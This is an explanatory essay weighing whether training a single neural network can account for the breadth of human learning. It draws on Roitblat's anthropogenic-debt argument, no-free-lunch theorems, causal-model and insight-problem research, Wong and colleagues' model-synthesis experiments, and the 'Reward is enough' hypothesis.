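# Can optimising a single model explain the generality of human learning?

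## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program acquires a skill from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots and image generators, engineers set up one large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a computer tunes them until the network's outputs fit the data. People learn things as varied as algebra, driving, how to read a friend's mood, and the rules of a card game explained five minutes ago. Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science disagree about whether tuning one network far enough could produce learning that broad.

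The central claim in the dispute is that training a machine only adjusts one model, whereas people build many models of the world, choose among them and combine them. According to this claim, training the machine on several tasks, or carrying over what it learned on one task to another, does not close the gap.

The many-models view combines arguments from several sources, none of which states it in exactly this form. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues for the part about machines. The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* argues for the part about building and combining models. An article in Communications of the ACM traces a similar picture of the mind to Marvin Minsky, who described it as a society of specialised agents. Defenders of the one-model view reply that optimising one network on broad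 enough data can produce the same generality. A third group thinks human learning is less general than either side assumes.

### Two things called a model

Much of the dispute depends on the word "model", which has two senses here. In machine learning, a model is usually a trained network, meaning one set of learned weights. GPT-4 is one model in this sense, even though it can write about many subjects.

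In the other sense, a model is a representation of how some part of the world works, from which a person or a program can derive predictions and answers. This is called a domain model. The Gradient essay gives the example that a roof blocks rain and keeps the ground underneath dry. According to the essay, domain models help to identify things, fill in missing facts (a mouse under the refrigerator is a mouse in the kitchen) and predict what comes next.

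Someone who says that a machine has one model and a person has many may be counting networks in the machine but domain models in the person, which is an unfair comparison. A brain is also one network, with one set of connections at any moment, so in the machine-learning sense each has one model. How many domain models a trained network contains is an empirical question that can't be answered by counting networks.

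The two senses can even meet in one system. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose that people meet a new question, such as a team's chances when its star player is out, by building a small model on the spot from whatever they know that seems relevant, and then reasoning inside it. In their computer version a language model writes the small model as a short program, and a separate procedure computes the answer from that program. One trained network thus turns out a fresh domain model for each question. (Statisticians have yet another use of the word, for the whole set of candidate explanations that they hand to a learning method. That set goes by the name "hypothesis space" below.)

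### Training as a search

A network is a function f(x; w), which takes an input x and returns an output that depends on the weights w. To train it, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs miss the data. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, a common choice is the average squared error:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

In gradient descent, the computer works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss L, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. The same procedure works for a line with two weights and a language model with hundreds of billions, although a language model's loss scores its predictions of the next word.

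The hypothesis space is the set of functions that the search can end up with. The inductive bias is the learner's tendency to favour some of these functions over others that fit the same data. This bias can be hard or soft. Linear regression has a hard bias because it fits only straight lines. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) gives its inductive bias as the assumption that the relationship is linear. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends a soft bias, which combines a very large hypothesis space with a preference for simple functions that the learner can override when simple functions fit the data poorly.

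### A line and a square

A person shown the points (0,0), (1,1), (2,4) and (3,9) sees the square law, y = x². A learner whose hypothesis space holds only straight lines, y = ax + b, can only adjust a and b, and its best fit is y = 3x − 1. This line misses every point by exactly 1, so the average squared error is 1. At x = 10 the line gives 29, while the square law gives 100.

More optimisation cannot help, because the search has already reached the loss's single lowest point, at a = 3 and b = −1. A faster computer would find the same line sooner. More data from the same law would change the line, but it would still be straight. If we widen the hypothesis space to y = ax² + bx + c, the same search finds a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, the error falls to zero, and the prediction at x = 10 is right.

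So far this looks like a victory for anyone who thinks that optimisation alone is too little. But widen the space once more, to include fourth powers. Now every function of the form

y = x² + k·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

passes through all four points, whatever the value of k, because the added term is zero at 0, 1, 2 and 3. At x = 10 the added term is 5,040k. With k = 0.01 the prediction is 150.4.

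| x | Square law | Best line | Fourth-power curve, k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 29 | 150.4 |

The square law and its fourth-power alternatives all have zero loss, so the loss cannot distinguish between them. Selecting k = 0 therefore requires an inductive bias, such as a rule to use the lowest power that fits.

Wilson's soft version penalises each coefficient, with larger penalties for higher powers of x. He tested it on data from three functions of differing complexity, comparing a second-order polynomial, a plain fifteenth-order polynomial and a fifteenth-order polynomial with the growing penalty. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the others on all three problems at every dataset size. These are toy problems with one input, but they show that a model with a wide hypothesis space can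 still perform well on little data.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer established in the 1990s, implies that no bias suits every problem. Averaged over all possible functions, no learner beats any other on cases outside its training data.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the result with a learner who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any prediction rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Its average error is therefore one half, the same as a coin flip's, and a rule that always bets against the pattern so far does as well as one that follows it.

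The theorem's average gives equal weight to every possible history. In such a world past cases carry no information about new ones, so nobody could learn anything. The theorem therefore doesn't show that each subject needs its own specially built learner, or that one network cannot serve for everything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to assume equal weighting, and they propose a weaker statement instead, that any fixed rule from data to conclusions does badly in some situation where another rule does well, so some bias is unavoidable. Wolpert himself, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), ties performance to how well an algorithm is aligned with the real world.

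The theorem does not favour the many-models view either. A collection of domain models with a rule for choosing among them is still one rule from data to conclusions, and its average over all possible functions is one half, the same as any other rule's. If human learning follows any such rule, the theorem applies to it too. People do well because the world has regularities that their biases happen to match.

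It is an open question how wide a range of data one bias can match. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the range is very wide, because real datasets from unrelated fields share a kind of simplicity, in that a short program can reproduce much of their structure. They rearranged the columns of tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into small images, then used these to train networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, although the images had no spatial structure. This is good evidence that one type of learner can serve many fields, but weaker evidence that one trained network can, since they trained a separate network on each dataset.

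### Three sharper forms of the claim

Unlike the straight-line learner, a large network can fit both lines and squares. Mathematicians proved in the late 1980s that a big enough network can come as close as one likes to any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. The complaint that training only adjusts one model therefore needs to be more exact, and there are three possible versions of it.

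One reading is that a single set of weights is too few. Suppose that half the data follow the line 3x − 1 and half follow the square law. No function of x alone can answer both 29 and 100 at x = 10. But add a second input s, which is 0 for cases of the line and 1 for cases of the square, and one formula with fixed coefficients holds both:

y = (1 − s)(3x − 1) + s·x²

One set of weights can therefore contain two domain models in principle, so the objection has to be that this may fail in practice. Learning one task might damage another in the same weights, or the network might be unable to work out the value of s when nobody supplies it.

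Another reading is that one fixed hypothesis space is too narrow. Roitblat lists seventeen things that people contribute to a generative AI system, including the number and types of layers, the connections between them, the training data and the training task. He lists only one contribution from the machine, the adjustment of parameters by gradient descent. In his view, people have done the hard part before training starts. He illustrates what is missing with an old puzzle. The task is to cover a checkerboard with 31 dominoes after two opposite corners, both red, have been removed, leaving 62 squares. A solver can try arrangements one by one for a very long time, or notice that the task is impossible because every domino covers one red square and one black, and 30 red and 32 black squares remain. The second approach depends on describing the problem differently, and Roitblat holds that current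 systems cannot make such a switch unless their designers built in both approaches.

For a large network this reading needs more support than it did for the straight line, since the space is already enormous. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet, the engineer who created the ARC puzzles for testing machine reasoning, argues that for exact step-by-step procedures, such as sorting a list or carrying digits in addition, there is often no network of reasonable size that computes them, or none that training can find. But the book also describes how, since 2024, newer systems search through candidate solutions or adjust some of their weights while they work on a problem. Such a system may solve problems that one pass through frozen weights cannot, so a limit on the network need not be a limit on the whole system. A program can also choose the hypothesis space instead of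 a person. Goldblum and colleagues let a program pick among many learning methods by testing each on data held back from training, and found that this selection reduced accuracy only slightly, even when the list of methods was long.

The last reading is that one training objective is too limited. The fourth-power curves above fit the data perfectly but give the wrong answer at x = 10. Chollet generalises this into what he calls the shortcut rule, that designers who optimise one measure of success achieve it but sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out. A network that learns to predict the next word might learn to represent the world the words describe, or it might learn surface regularities that score equally well. On this reading, more weights would not solve the problem, though richer data might. Every extra data point from the true law rules out some of its rivals, and a single point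 at x = 4 would rule out every curve in that family except the square law.

Someone can hold one of these readings and reject the other two, and an experiment that counts against one may leave the others standing.

### Terms for the tests

Transfer learning means training a model on one task or dataset so that it learns another faster or better. A hospital with a few hundred scans might start from a network already trained on millions of ordinary photographs. In multi-task training, one network learns several tasks at once, using some or all of the same weights for each.

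In in-context learning, a network performs a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For instance, a user might enter three invented words with their plurals, and the network gives the plural of a fourth. Chollet contends that the network only retrieves a function it memorised during training, but other researchers dispute this.

The training distribution is the range of cases the training data came from, together with how often each case occurs. Out-of-distribution generalisation is correct performance on cases outside that range. Correctly predicting the value at x = 10 is a small example, since the data stopped at x = 3. It is much harder to tell whether a case is out of distribution for a language model, because few people outside the company that trained it know what the data contained.

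Model selection is choosing which of several known domain models fits the case at hand, as when a student decides that a problem needs the square law rather than the line. Model composition is joining parts of known domain models into a new one. The Gradient essay gives a minimal example in algebra. One model is x = 15 + z, and another is 3x + 4 = y. Combining them gives y = 3z + 49, a relation between y and z that neither equation contains alone. The two equations are easy to combine because x stands for the same thing in both, and according to the essay, a person has usually ensured that it does.

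## The case that people learn by building and combining many models

In the algebra example, a person did the preparatory work needed to combine the two equations. Roitblat calls such work anthropogenic debt, meaning the part of a machine's solution that its human designers supply. On his account, a machine would have to produce that part itself to count as generally intelligent.

### What people supply

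Roitblat starts from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's 2012 statement that learning consists of representation, evaluation and optimisation. Representation is the form in which the machine receives the problem, including the set of possible solutions. Evaluation is the measure of how good a solution is, and optimisation is the search for the best one. For the straight-line learner above, the representation is the formula y = ax + b, the evaluation is the average squared error, and the optimisation is gradient descent. According to Roitblat, people supply the representation and the evaluation. For example, chess programs became possible once somebody described the game as a branching tree of moves and replies, which left the computer only to search the branches. He argues that calling the program intelligent is like crediting a runner with a marathon when she drove to within a few feet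 of the finish and walked across the line.

Roitblat uses a set of visual puzzles by Mikhail Bongard as an example. The solver sees six drawings on the left and six on the right, and has to state what the left-hand drawings have in common that the right-hand ones lack, which could be any visual feature. In 2018 a programmer named Kharagorgiev tried deep learning on these puzzles. He first trained a network on a million images built from 24 basic drawing units, such as circles and polylines. He then showed the system five drawings from each side of a puzzle and had it choose which of two further drawings belonged on the left. The system did passably well. Roitblat gives Kharagorgiev most of the credit for this, because he had turned an open question into a multiple-choice one and had picked the drawing units.

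This argument draws on a distinction that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made in 1973. A well-structured problem has a starting point, a goal, a set of allowed moves and a test for success, while an ill-structured problem lacks some of these. Protecting Venice from the sea is an ill-structured problem because people first have to decide whether to raise the city, build barriers or reduce carbon emissions. Gradient descent works only on well-structured problems, and Roitblat objects that people structure those problems for it.

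This argument explains where a system's abilities came from, but not what the system can do once it has them. People also borrow their representations. A pupil learns decimal notation and algebra from teachers, who got them from a handful of inventors, and the layout of the pupil's brain came from evolution. If borrowing representations disqualified a learner, most people would be disqualified too. The argument therefore needs the further claim that people can produce a new representation when the borrowed ones fail, and that machines can't. Roitblat's evidence for this claim comes from insight problems.

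### Changing the representation

Roitblat contrasts insight problems with path problems in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*. In a path problem, the solver starts with a description of the problem, a goal and a set of moves, and can usually tell whether a move has brought the goal closer. In an insight problem, the solver has to find a useful description first, and may see no sign of progress until the problem is nearly solved.

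The checkerboard with two missing red corners shows what changing the description of a problem involves. In the obvious description, a state is the position of every domino laid so far, and a move lays one more. Roitblat says that even the undamaged board has more than 12 million complete coverings. A thousand failed attempts on the damaged board would not prove that the next one will fail.

The colour count uses only two numbers, r for the uncovered red squares and b for the uncovered black ones. They start at 30 and 32, and every domino lowers both by 1, so b − r stays at 2. A complete covering would require b − r to be 0, so no sequence of moves can produce one.

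The second description omits almost everything in the first but is still enough for a proof. The proof also works for other boards with an even number of squares on each side, while the trial-and-error solver has to start again with every larger board. If each side has n squares, removing two red squares leaves n²/2 black squares and n²/2 − 2 red ones, so the difference is still 2.

Counting colours does not always work, though. If we start with a whole board and remove the two red squares that touch a black corner, along with two black squares elsewhere, 30 squares of each colour remain, but no domino can cover the corner because it has no neighbour left. Counting can prove that a covering is impossible, but not that one exists. The puzzle is a small example of the many-models view, because a good solver needs more than one description of the board and a way to tell which will help.

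Roitblat's other examples are similar. Königsberg had seven bridges joining four areas of land, and the puzzle is to cross each bridge exactly once in a single walk. The solver can ignore the streets and count the bridges at each area. Passing through an area uses up two bridges, so only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number. All four areas have an odd number, so there is no such walk. In a puzzle that the psychologist Norman Maier studied in 1931, two strings hang from a ceiling, too far apart for one person to hold both. The solution is to tie a screwdriver to one string and swing it, which requires the solver to stop thinking of the screwdriver as a tool for turning screws.

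Roitblat himself writes that relatively little is known about how people solve insight problems, partly because solvers find it hard to describe their steps. The word "insight" names what people achieve but doesn't explain how they do it. Insight might be a quick, unconscious search through descriptions that the person learned earlier for other purposes. If so, people and trained networks would differ only in degree.

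### Learning as the building of causal models

According to an influential view in cognitive science, people learn mainly by building causal models, which represent what causes what in a domain. A pattern recogniser links inputs to outputs, but someone with a causal model can also explain what happened, imagine what would have happened under different conditions, and plan for a goal that nobody mentioned during learning. Some of the knowledge that supports this learning is present by about two months, when infants already expect objects to go on existing while out of sight and to move along unbroken paths.

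In 2016 Adam Lerer and colleagues at Facebook trained a network to predict whether small towers of toy blocks would fall. It matched people on photographs of real towers and beat them on computer-generated images, but it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes and could predict only whether a tower would fall. A person looking at the same tower can also say which way it will fall, or what would happen if somebody glued two blocks together or replaced the wood with lead. If people run a rough simulation of the tower in their heads, all of these answers come from one domain model.

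The best-known comparison uses Frostbite, an old video game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a method for training a network to play such games from the screen image and the score. After about 924 hours of Frostbite, their network reached less than a tenth of the score of a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. An improved version later reached 172% of the tester's score, so the low score was not a limit of networks in general, but after five hours of play its performance was still close to random. In an informal trial on themselves, two cognitive scientists watched two minutes of expert play and matched the tester after 15 to 20 minutes of practice. People can also use what they already know about the game's ice and bears to pursue a new goal, such as getting the lowest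 possible score or beating a friend by only a little. The 2015 network had learned to maximise one score and would have needed retraining.

One objection is that the person had watched objects move for decades and had played other games, whereas the network started from random weights. People who defend the causal-model view accept this and reply that prior knowledge is their point, since nobody learns from scratch. That describes people fairly, but it is limited evidence against training one network, because it compares an experienced adult with a network that had experience of only a single game. A network with broad training would be a closer match for the adult, and the comparison did not include one.

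### A society of specialised parts

Critics of current machine learning argue from how the mind is organised as well as from people's causal knowledge. *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, a Communications of the ACM article co-written by the psychologist Gary Marcus, argues that any theory that reduces intelligence to one principle will fail. It draws on Minsky's society of mind, in which drinking a cup of tea involves one agent for grasping, one for balancing, one for thirst and several for moving. The article contrasts this with end-to-end training, in which a single network learns the entire route from raw input to final output without a designer dividing the job into stages.

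As a practical example, the article compares two driving systems. In 2016 the chip company Nvidia trained one fairly uniform network to turn camera pixels directly into steering and acceleration. It could keep to a lane, and it typically drove for a few hours before a human had to step in. Waymo's more modular system typically went thousands of hours, and it could also change lanes and navigate. It's hard to draw much from this, since the two projects also differed in sensors, maps and money, any of which could account for the gap. Marcus's own work on English verbs is a cleaner case because it concerns one small task. From children's errors, he and Steven Pinker concluded that speakers form regular past tenses such as "walked" by a rule, but produce irregular ones such as "sang" from a network of associations.

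However, Minsky's claim is about mechanisms, whereas the many-models view is about representations. A system with a dozen separate modules might still hold only a single, poor model of a domain. Evidence that adult minds have specialised parts also doesn't show how those parts arose. Evolution may have built them in, or a single learning process may have formed them from uniform material. Only the first would be a problem for people who want to train one network on everything.

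### A small domain model for each question

Wong and colleagues implemented the many-models view as a computer program, which makes it much easier to test. They start from a weakness in the causal models that psychologists write by hand. Each model covers one topic and includes only the variables its author thought of. A hand-written model of tug-of-war has no variable for a pulled muscle or an energy drink, but a person who hears about either one will immediately take it into account.

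Call the task τ, everything the person knows K, and the answer A. A perfect reasoner would work out P(A | τ, K), the probability of each answer given the task and all that knowledge. No one has time for this, and most of what a person knows is irrelevant to any one question. Wong and colleagues therefore propose two approximations:

P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | M)

K′ is the small part of K that bears on the task. M is an ad-hoc model, meaning a domain model that the reasoner builds from K′ for this occasion. The first approximation is poor if the reasoner fails to recall something relevant, and the second is poor if M leaves out a variable or connects the variables wrongly. If both are good, the reasoner can think carefully about a few things and still draw on anything she knows.

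The Model Synthesis Architecture does this in four steps. Suppose the text describes a tug-of-war tournament in which Kay wins the first match but pulls a shoulder muscle.

1. A language model translates each sentence and each question into a line of code. The line about Kay refers to a pulled muscle even though nothing in the program defines one yet.
2. The language model writes down relevant background knowledge in ordinary English, for instance that such injuries are rare and weaken an athlete in later matches. It also lists which variables depend on which. It does this eight times, scores the results, and passes on the best.
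3. The language model turns this text into a program in WebPPL, a programming language for describing chance events. In one such program, an athlete has a 5% chance of pulling a shoulder muscle in any match and afterwards pulls with 70% of her normal strength.
4. A standard algorithm, with no language model involved, computes the answers. It runs the program again and again, throws away every run that contradicts the reported results, and looks at the answers in the runs that remain. Statisticians call this rejection sampling.

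A simpler example with invented numbers shows what the last step does. Suppose half of all athletes are strong and half are weak. A strong athlete wins unless she slacks off, which she does one time in five. A weak athlete wins only when her opponent slacks off, which also happens one time in five. Val wins three matches and loses the fourth. The probability of that record is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 for a strong athlete and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 for a weak one, so the odds that Val is strong are 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If the computer ran this program 1,000 times, about 54 runs would show three wins and then a loss, and Val would be strong in about 51 of them.

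After the three wins, the probability that Val was strong was 98.5%, so the loss barely lowered it. But the loss raised the probability that she slacked off in the fourth match from 20% to about 95%. The two answers are consistent because both come from the same few variables. Wong and colleagues call this local coherence, and it is the main thing they expect from people who reason with a domain model.

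### The Model Olympics

To find out whether people reason this way, Wong and colleagues wrote short stories about sports tournaments and had people answer eight questions about each. Three questions were about a lasting trait, such as an athlete's strength, three were about something that changes from match to match, such as effort, and two called for predictions about a new match. Participants gave five answers to every question, so that anyone torn between two possibilities could show it. Each of the three experiments left more for participants to fill in than the one before.

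| Experiment | Judges | What the story supplied | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | The relevant variables and how they affect the result | Tug-of-war, canoe racing, biathlon |
| 2 | 80 | The names of the main variables only | Tug-of-war, canoe racing, biathlon |
| 3 | 20 | As in experiment 2, plus a new detail written by another participant | Tug-of-war, canoe racing |

The language model inside the architecture was Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024. Wong and colleagues also tested it alone as a baseline, both answering directly and answering after reasoning in words. The comparison is useful because both sides used the same trained network and differed in whether its knowledge went through an explicit program. For the first two experiments, they also wrote programs for the sports by hand.

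They measured how closely the machine's average answers correlated with people's, and how much the distribution of its answers would have to be shifted to match theirs. As a benchmark, they split the participants at random and compared the two halves, because no theory can be expected to predict people's answers better than other people's answers do.

In all three experiments, the architecture generally matched people about as closely on both measures as the two halves of the group matched each other. Its advantage over the language model alone was larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, although the two sports had nearly the same causal structure. Psychologists have published similar tug-of-war problems for years, so the language model's training data may have included them, but the canoe stories were new. The architecture and the language model differed little on biathlon, a sport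 participants said they didn't know. The gap was widest in experiment 3, where the stories contained details that no hand-written program was designed to handle.

In some stories, the language model wrongly reversed its estimate of who was faster after one surprising loss, despite stronger evidence from the earlier results. People adjusted their estimates more moderately, as in the example of Val. Wong and colleagues describe this analysis as tentative.

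### How much the fit can support

These results are good evidence that people's judgments about a new situation are consistent with one another, as if they came from a small causal model. They are weaker evidence that training one network cannot produce such judgments.

A trained network, Llama-3.1-70B, carried out most of the steps. It selected the relevant knowledge, specified how the variables depend on each other, and wrote the program. In these tests it could not reliably compute the consequences, and the sampling algorithm did that instead. An advocate of the one-model view could reasonably say that the network had already learned the ingredients of many domain models and needed only a reliable way to calculate with them. The baseline was also modest by 2026 standards. Wong and colleagues expected newer reasoning systems to do better when answering from the stories alone and also to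 write better programs, and they left open which improvement would be larger.

Roitblat's debt applies here too, because the researchers had prepared complete example programs for the other sports and included them in the prompts. In experiment 3, the architecture could not interpret comments such as one about an athlete who was fast until he rolled his ankle, because it had no way to represent the order of events. It handled them once the researchers added an example that included time order. Wong and colleagues report that the system could often rearrange the concepts in its examples into a program for a new sport, but struggled to invent a missing concept. Solving the checkerboard problem requires inventing such a concept.

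The experiments also don't show people combining several domain models at once. Each simulated participant built a single program per story, and Wong and colleagues leave it to future work whether real people use more than one. Each program does combine parts, since strength, effort and an injury all affect how hard an athlete pulls, but those parts belong to one familiar subject. No story required a participant to combine, say, a domain model of the weather with one of a rival's finances.

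The stories were also less open-ended than the term "open-world" might suggest. Twenty people wrote 81 new details for experiment 3, and the researchers kept nine. They favoured comments about one athlete and one event over general ones, such as a remark that it was raining.

A more basic difficulty is that a close match between a program's answers and people's does not show that people run such a program. Any process that weighs evidence sensibly will give similar answers, including one that has simply had a lot of practice. Roitblat argues against AI benchmarks that success on a test never shows which method produced it, and this argument applies equally to the evidence for his own view.

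A wrong answer can reveal more about how someone reasoned than a correct one, because there are many ways to be wrong. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles. In these puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers took a program that solves the puzzle correctly, had a language model propose small edits to it, and kept an edited program only if it produced the same wrong grid that a person had drawn. They found such programs for 49% of the wrong attempts they examined.

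On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, the recovered programs were 19% shorter than the correct program, whereas the same procedure shortened programs by only 5% when its target was the correct grid. About a fifth of the reproduced errors came from rules that worked for some of the example pairs but failed on others. This looks like people building a rule and settling for one that is too simple, which supports the view that people learn by building models but suggests they don't always do it well.

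But the language model saw each wrong answer before it proposed the edits, so it explained the errors after the fact. LeGris and colleagues also caution that their programs do not describe how a person arrived at the rule. When they ran the procedure on the errors of AI reasoning systems, it reproduced about half of those too, and the rules again tended to be too simple or to fit only part of the evidence. If such errors are a sign of rule building in people, they suggest that trained networks build rules as well.

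### Problems with no known answer

Roitblat accepts that a language model can explain the checkerboard problem, because the solution is all over the web. But he predicts that such systems would not be able to solve an insight problem to which nobody knows the answer. This is his sharpest prediction, and it doesn't depend on any theory of how people think.

Mathematics offers suitable cases. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems that he could not solve. AI systems had solved a few of them by early 2026, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, pointed out through its *FrontierMath* project that these successes were hard to interpret, because it was unclear whether the problems mattered and how hard anyone had tried to solve them before.

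Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a stricter test in September. It has 68 problems, all of which were open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The system works without human help, gets one attempt per problem, and can spend up to $300 and 72 hours on it. Of the five systems in the first run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

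More solutions followed quickly, and by late October 2026 Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so AI systems working alone had solved at most 17. None of the systems Epoch AI had tested by then could have learned the answers in training, because their training data ended no later than June 2026 and every solution came after that.

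Two solved problems are enough to refute the claim that these systems can only report solutions people have already found and written about. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own by July 2026, and cites another example, the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

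It is less certain whether the two solutions involved insight in Roitblat's sense. A long and clever search for a counterexample can disprove a conjecture, and that would be closer to laying dominoes than to counting colours. Roitblat could say that the solved problems were of that kind. He could also repeat that solving a problem does not show how it was solved, but if he relies on that alone, no solution could ever count against his prediction. A better check is to read how the system reached its solutions. Epoch AI has published transcripts of some of its own attempts, including the system's reasoning and the code it ran, and a mathematician could look in them for the point where the system dropped one description of the problem and took up another.

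The 66 failures are only weak support for Roitblat's argument. Human mathematicians had not solved those problems either, and nobody has measured how many a mathematician would solve in 72 hours. A system could score low on such problems and still be very good at ordinary insight problems.

This narrows Roitblat's claim about anthropogenic debt but doesn't refute it. Bloom picked the problems, people put them into a form a computer can check, and Lean supplied a perfect test of success. In the terms Roitblat borrowed from Domingos, people still provided the evaluation and part of the representation. But anyone who tries to solve the mutilated checkerboard problem gets the same kind of help, since someone else has removed the corners, counted the dominoes and asked the question.

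## The case that training one network is enough

Defenders of the one-model view argue that people need not build a model of each domain, though they can accept that people choose the training data and the measure of success. If the data are varied enough, they argue, a network can score well only by representing how the world works in many domains, so training it to score well will produce those representations.

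### From prediction to many domain models

The argument has four steps.

1. No system can predict varied data well without many domain models.
2. Training lowers the prediction error, so it favours weights that hold many domain models.
3. If the data come from more tasks than the weights could store, training also favours weights that can learn a new task from a few examples.
4. One outer optimisation, which adjusts the weights, can therefore produce many inner models.

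Suppose the training data are short lists of points, half following the line from earlier, y = 3x − 1, and half following the square, y = x². The network receives the previous points in a list before it predicts the next y. If it ignores them, the best it can do is predict the average of the two formulas. At x = 10 it predicts 64.5, halfway between 29 and 100, and its squared error is about 1,260 every time. A network that contains both formulas can use the previous points to select the one that applies. One point is enough if x is a whole number, because the two formulas never give the same y there. The weights with the lowest loss therefore contain two domain models and a way to select between them.

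Now suppose that every list follows its own straight line. No network can store them all, since there are infinitely many. But two points determine a line, so the network could predict every list if its weights computed

y = y₁ + (y₂ − y₁)(x − x₁)/(x₂ − x₁)

From the points (1, 5) and (3, 11), this formula gives 32 at x = 10, which is correct for the line y = 3x + 2. That line may never have appeared in the network's training data. In effect, the network has built a new domain model from two examples, which is a simple case of in-context learning. Researchers call training that produces this ability meta-learning, or learning to learn.

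The first step is harder to defend with real data, because a huge table of memorised answers, or a patchwork of rough rules, might predict almost as well as a set of domain models. Defenders need a reason to think that such substitutes eventually stop predicting well enough.

### Reward in place of prediction

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind offer such a reason, although they argue for reward rather than prediction. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that measures progress towards a goal. The researchers propose that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. A squirrel trying to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember where they are, and bluff so that other squirrels don't steal them. Even a very simple goal can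 require many abilities if the world is complex. An agent that earned one point for each round pebble might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually run a company that collects pebbles.

They also explain why such an agent has to learn. A person might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, hunt or farm, and live through locusts or war, and each life needs different detailed knowledge. An agent that cannot hold the knowledge for every possible life has to acquire what its own life requires. This is a good argument against the table of memorised answers, because there are soon more possible situations than any table can hold. It is weaker against the patchwork of rough rules, which can cover many situations with few resources.

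Proponents' main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the end of the game. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned all of them from this one reward and found new openings. This shows that one objective can produce many abilities. It doesn't show that one network can play many games, because AlphaZero used a separately trained network for each kind of game.

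Silver and colleagues do not think that prediction is enough, because a system that predicts well still has no rule for choosing what to do. They add that learning from a fixed dataset works only for problems whose solutions are already largely in the data. For example, a system is unlikely to learn how to build a nut harvester from records of squirrels collecting nuts.

### Roitblat's reply

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Roitblat calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He also finds it circular, because Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the pursuit of reward. He compares them to the student in Molière's play who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

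The charge of circularity is only partly fair. It is close to trivial that an agent which maximises reward achieves its goal, but the claim that an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would acquire language could turn out to be false. The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. The hypothesis concerns a good agent in a rich environment, and Silver and colleagues allow that such an agent may need algorithms nobody has discovered. If an agent never acquired language, a defender could always say that the agent was too weak or its environment too poor.

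Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among alternatives that already exist, so a mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. AlphaZero's designers supplied its tree of possible moves, as the designers of earlier chess programs did, and Roitblat sees no evidence that AlphaZero could learn Monopoly.

The argument here depends largely on what counts as an alternative. People gave AlphaZero the legal moves, but not the openings it made out of them. Gradient descent forms whatever the network ends up with through many small changes, rather than picking from a list of finished domain models. Roitblat's point about the format of the problem is stronger. AlphaZero could only take in a board position and return probabilities for moves, and no amount of reward would have changed that. A language model's format is much less restrictive, because people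 can put most problems into words.

### General abilities without inborn ideas

The two sides also disagree about how much a learner may start with. Marcus treats cognition as a function of algorithms, formats for representing knowledge, innate knowledge, and experience. On his reading, empiricists, who hold that knowledge comes from experience, set innate knowledge and formats to zero, keep the algorithms to a minimum, and leave the rest to experience. Buckner (2023), in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, considers this a caricature. Locke and Hume thought the mind gets its ideas from experience, but they took for granted that people are born able to remember, imagine and reflect. Buckner argues that deep learning supports this moderate position.

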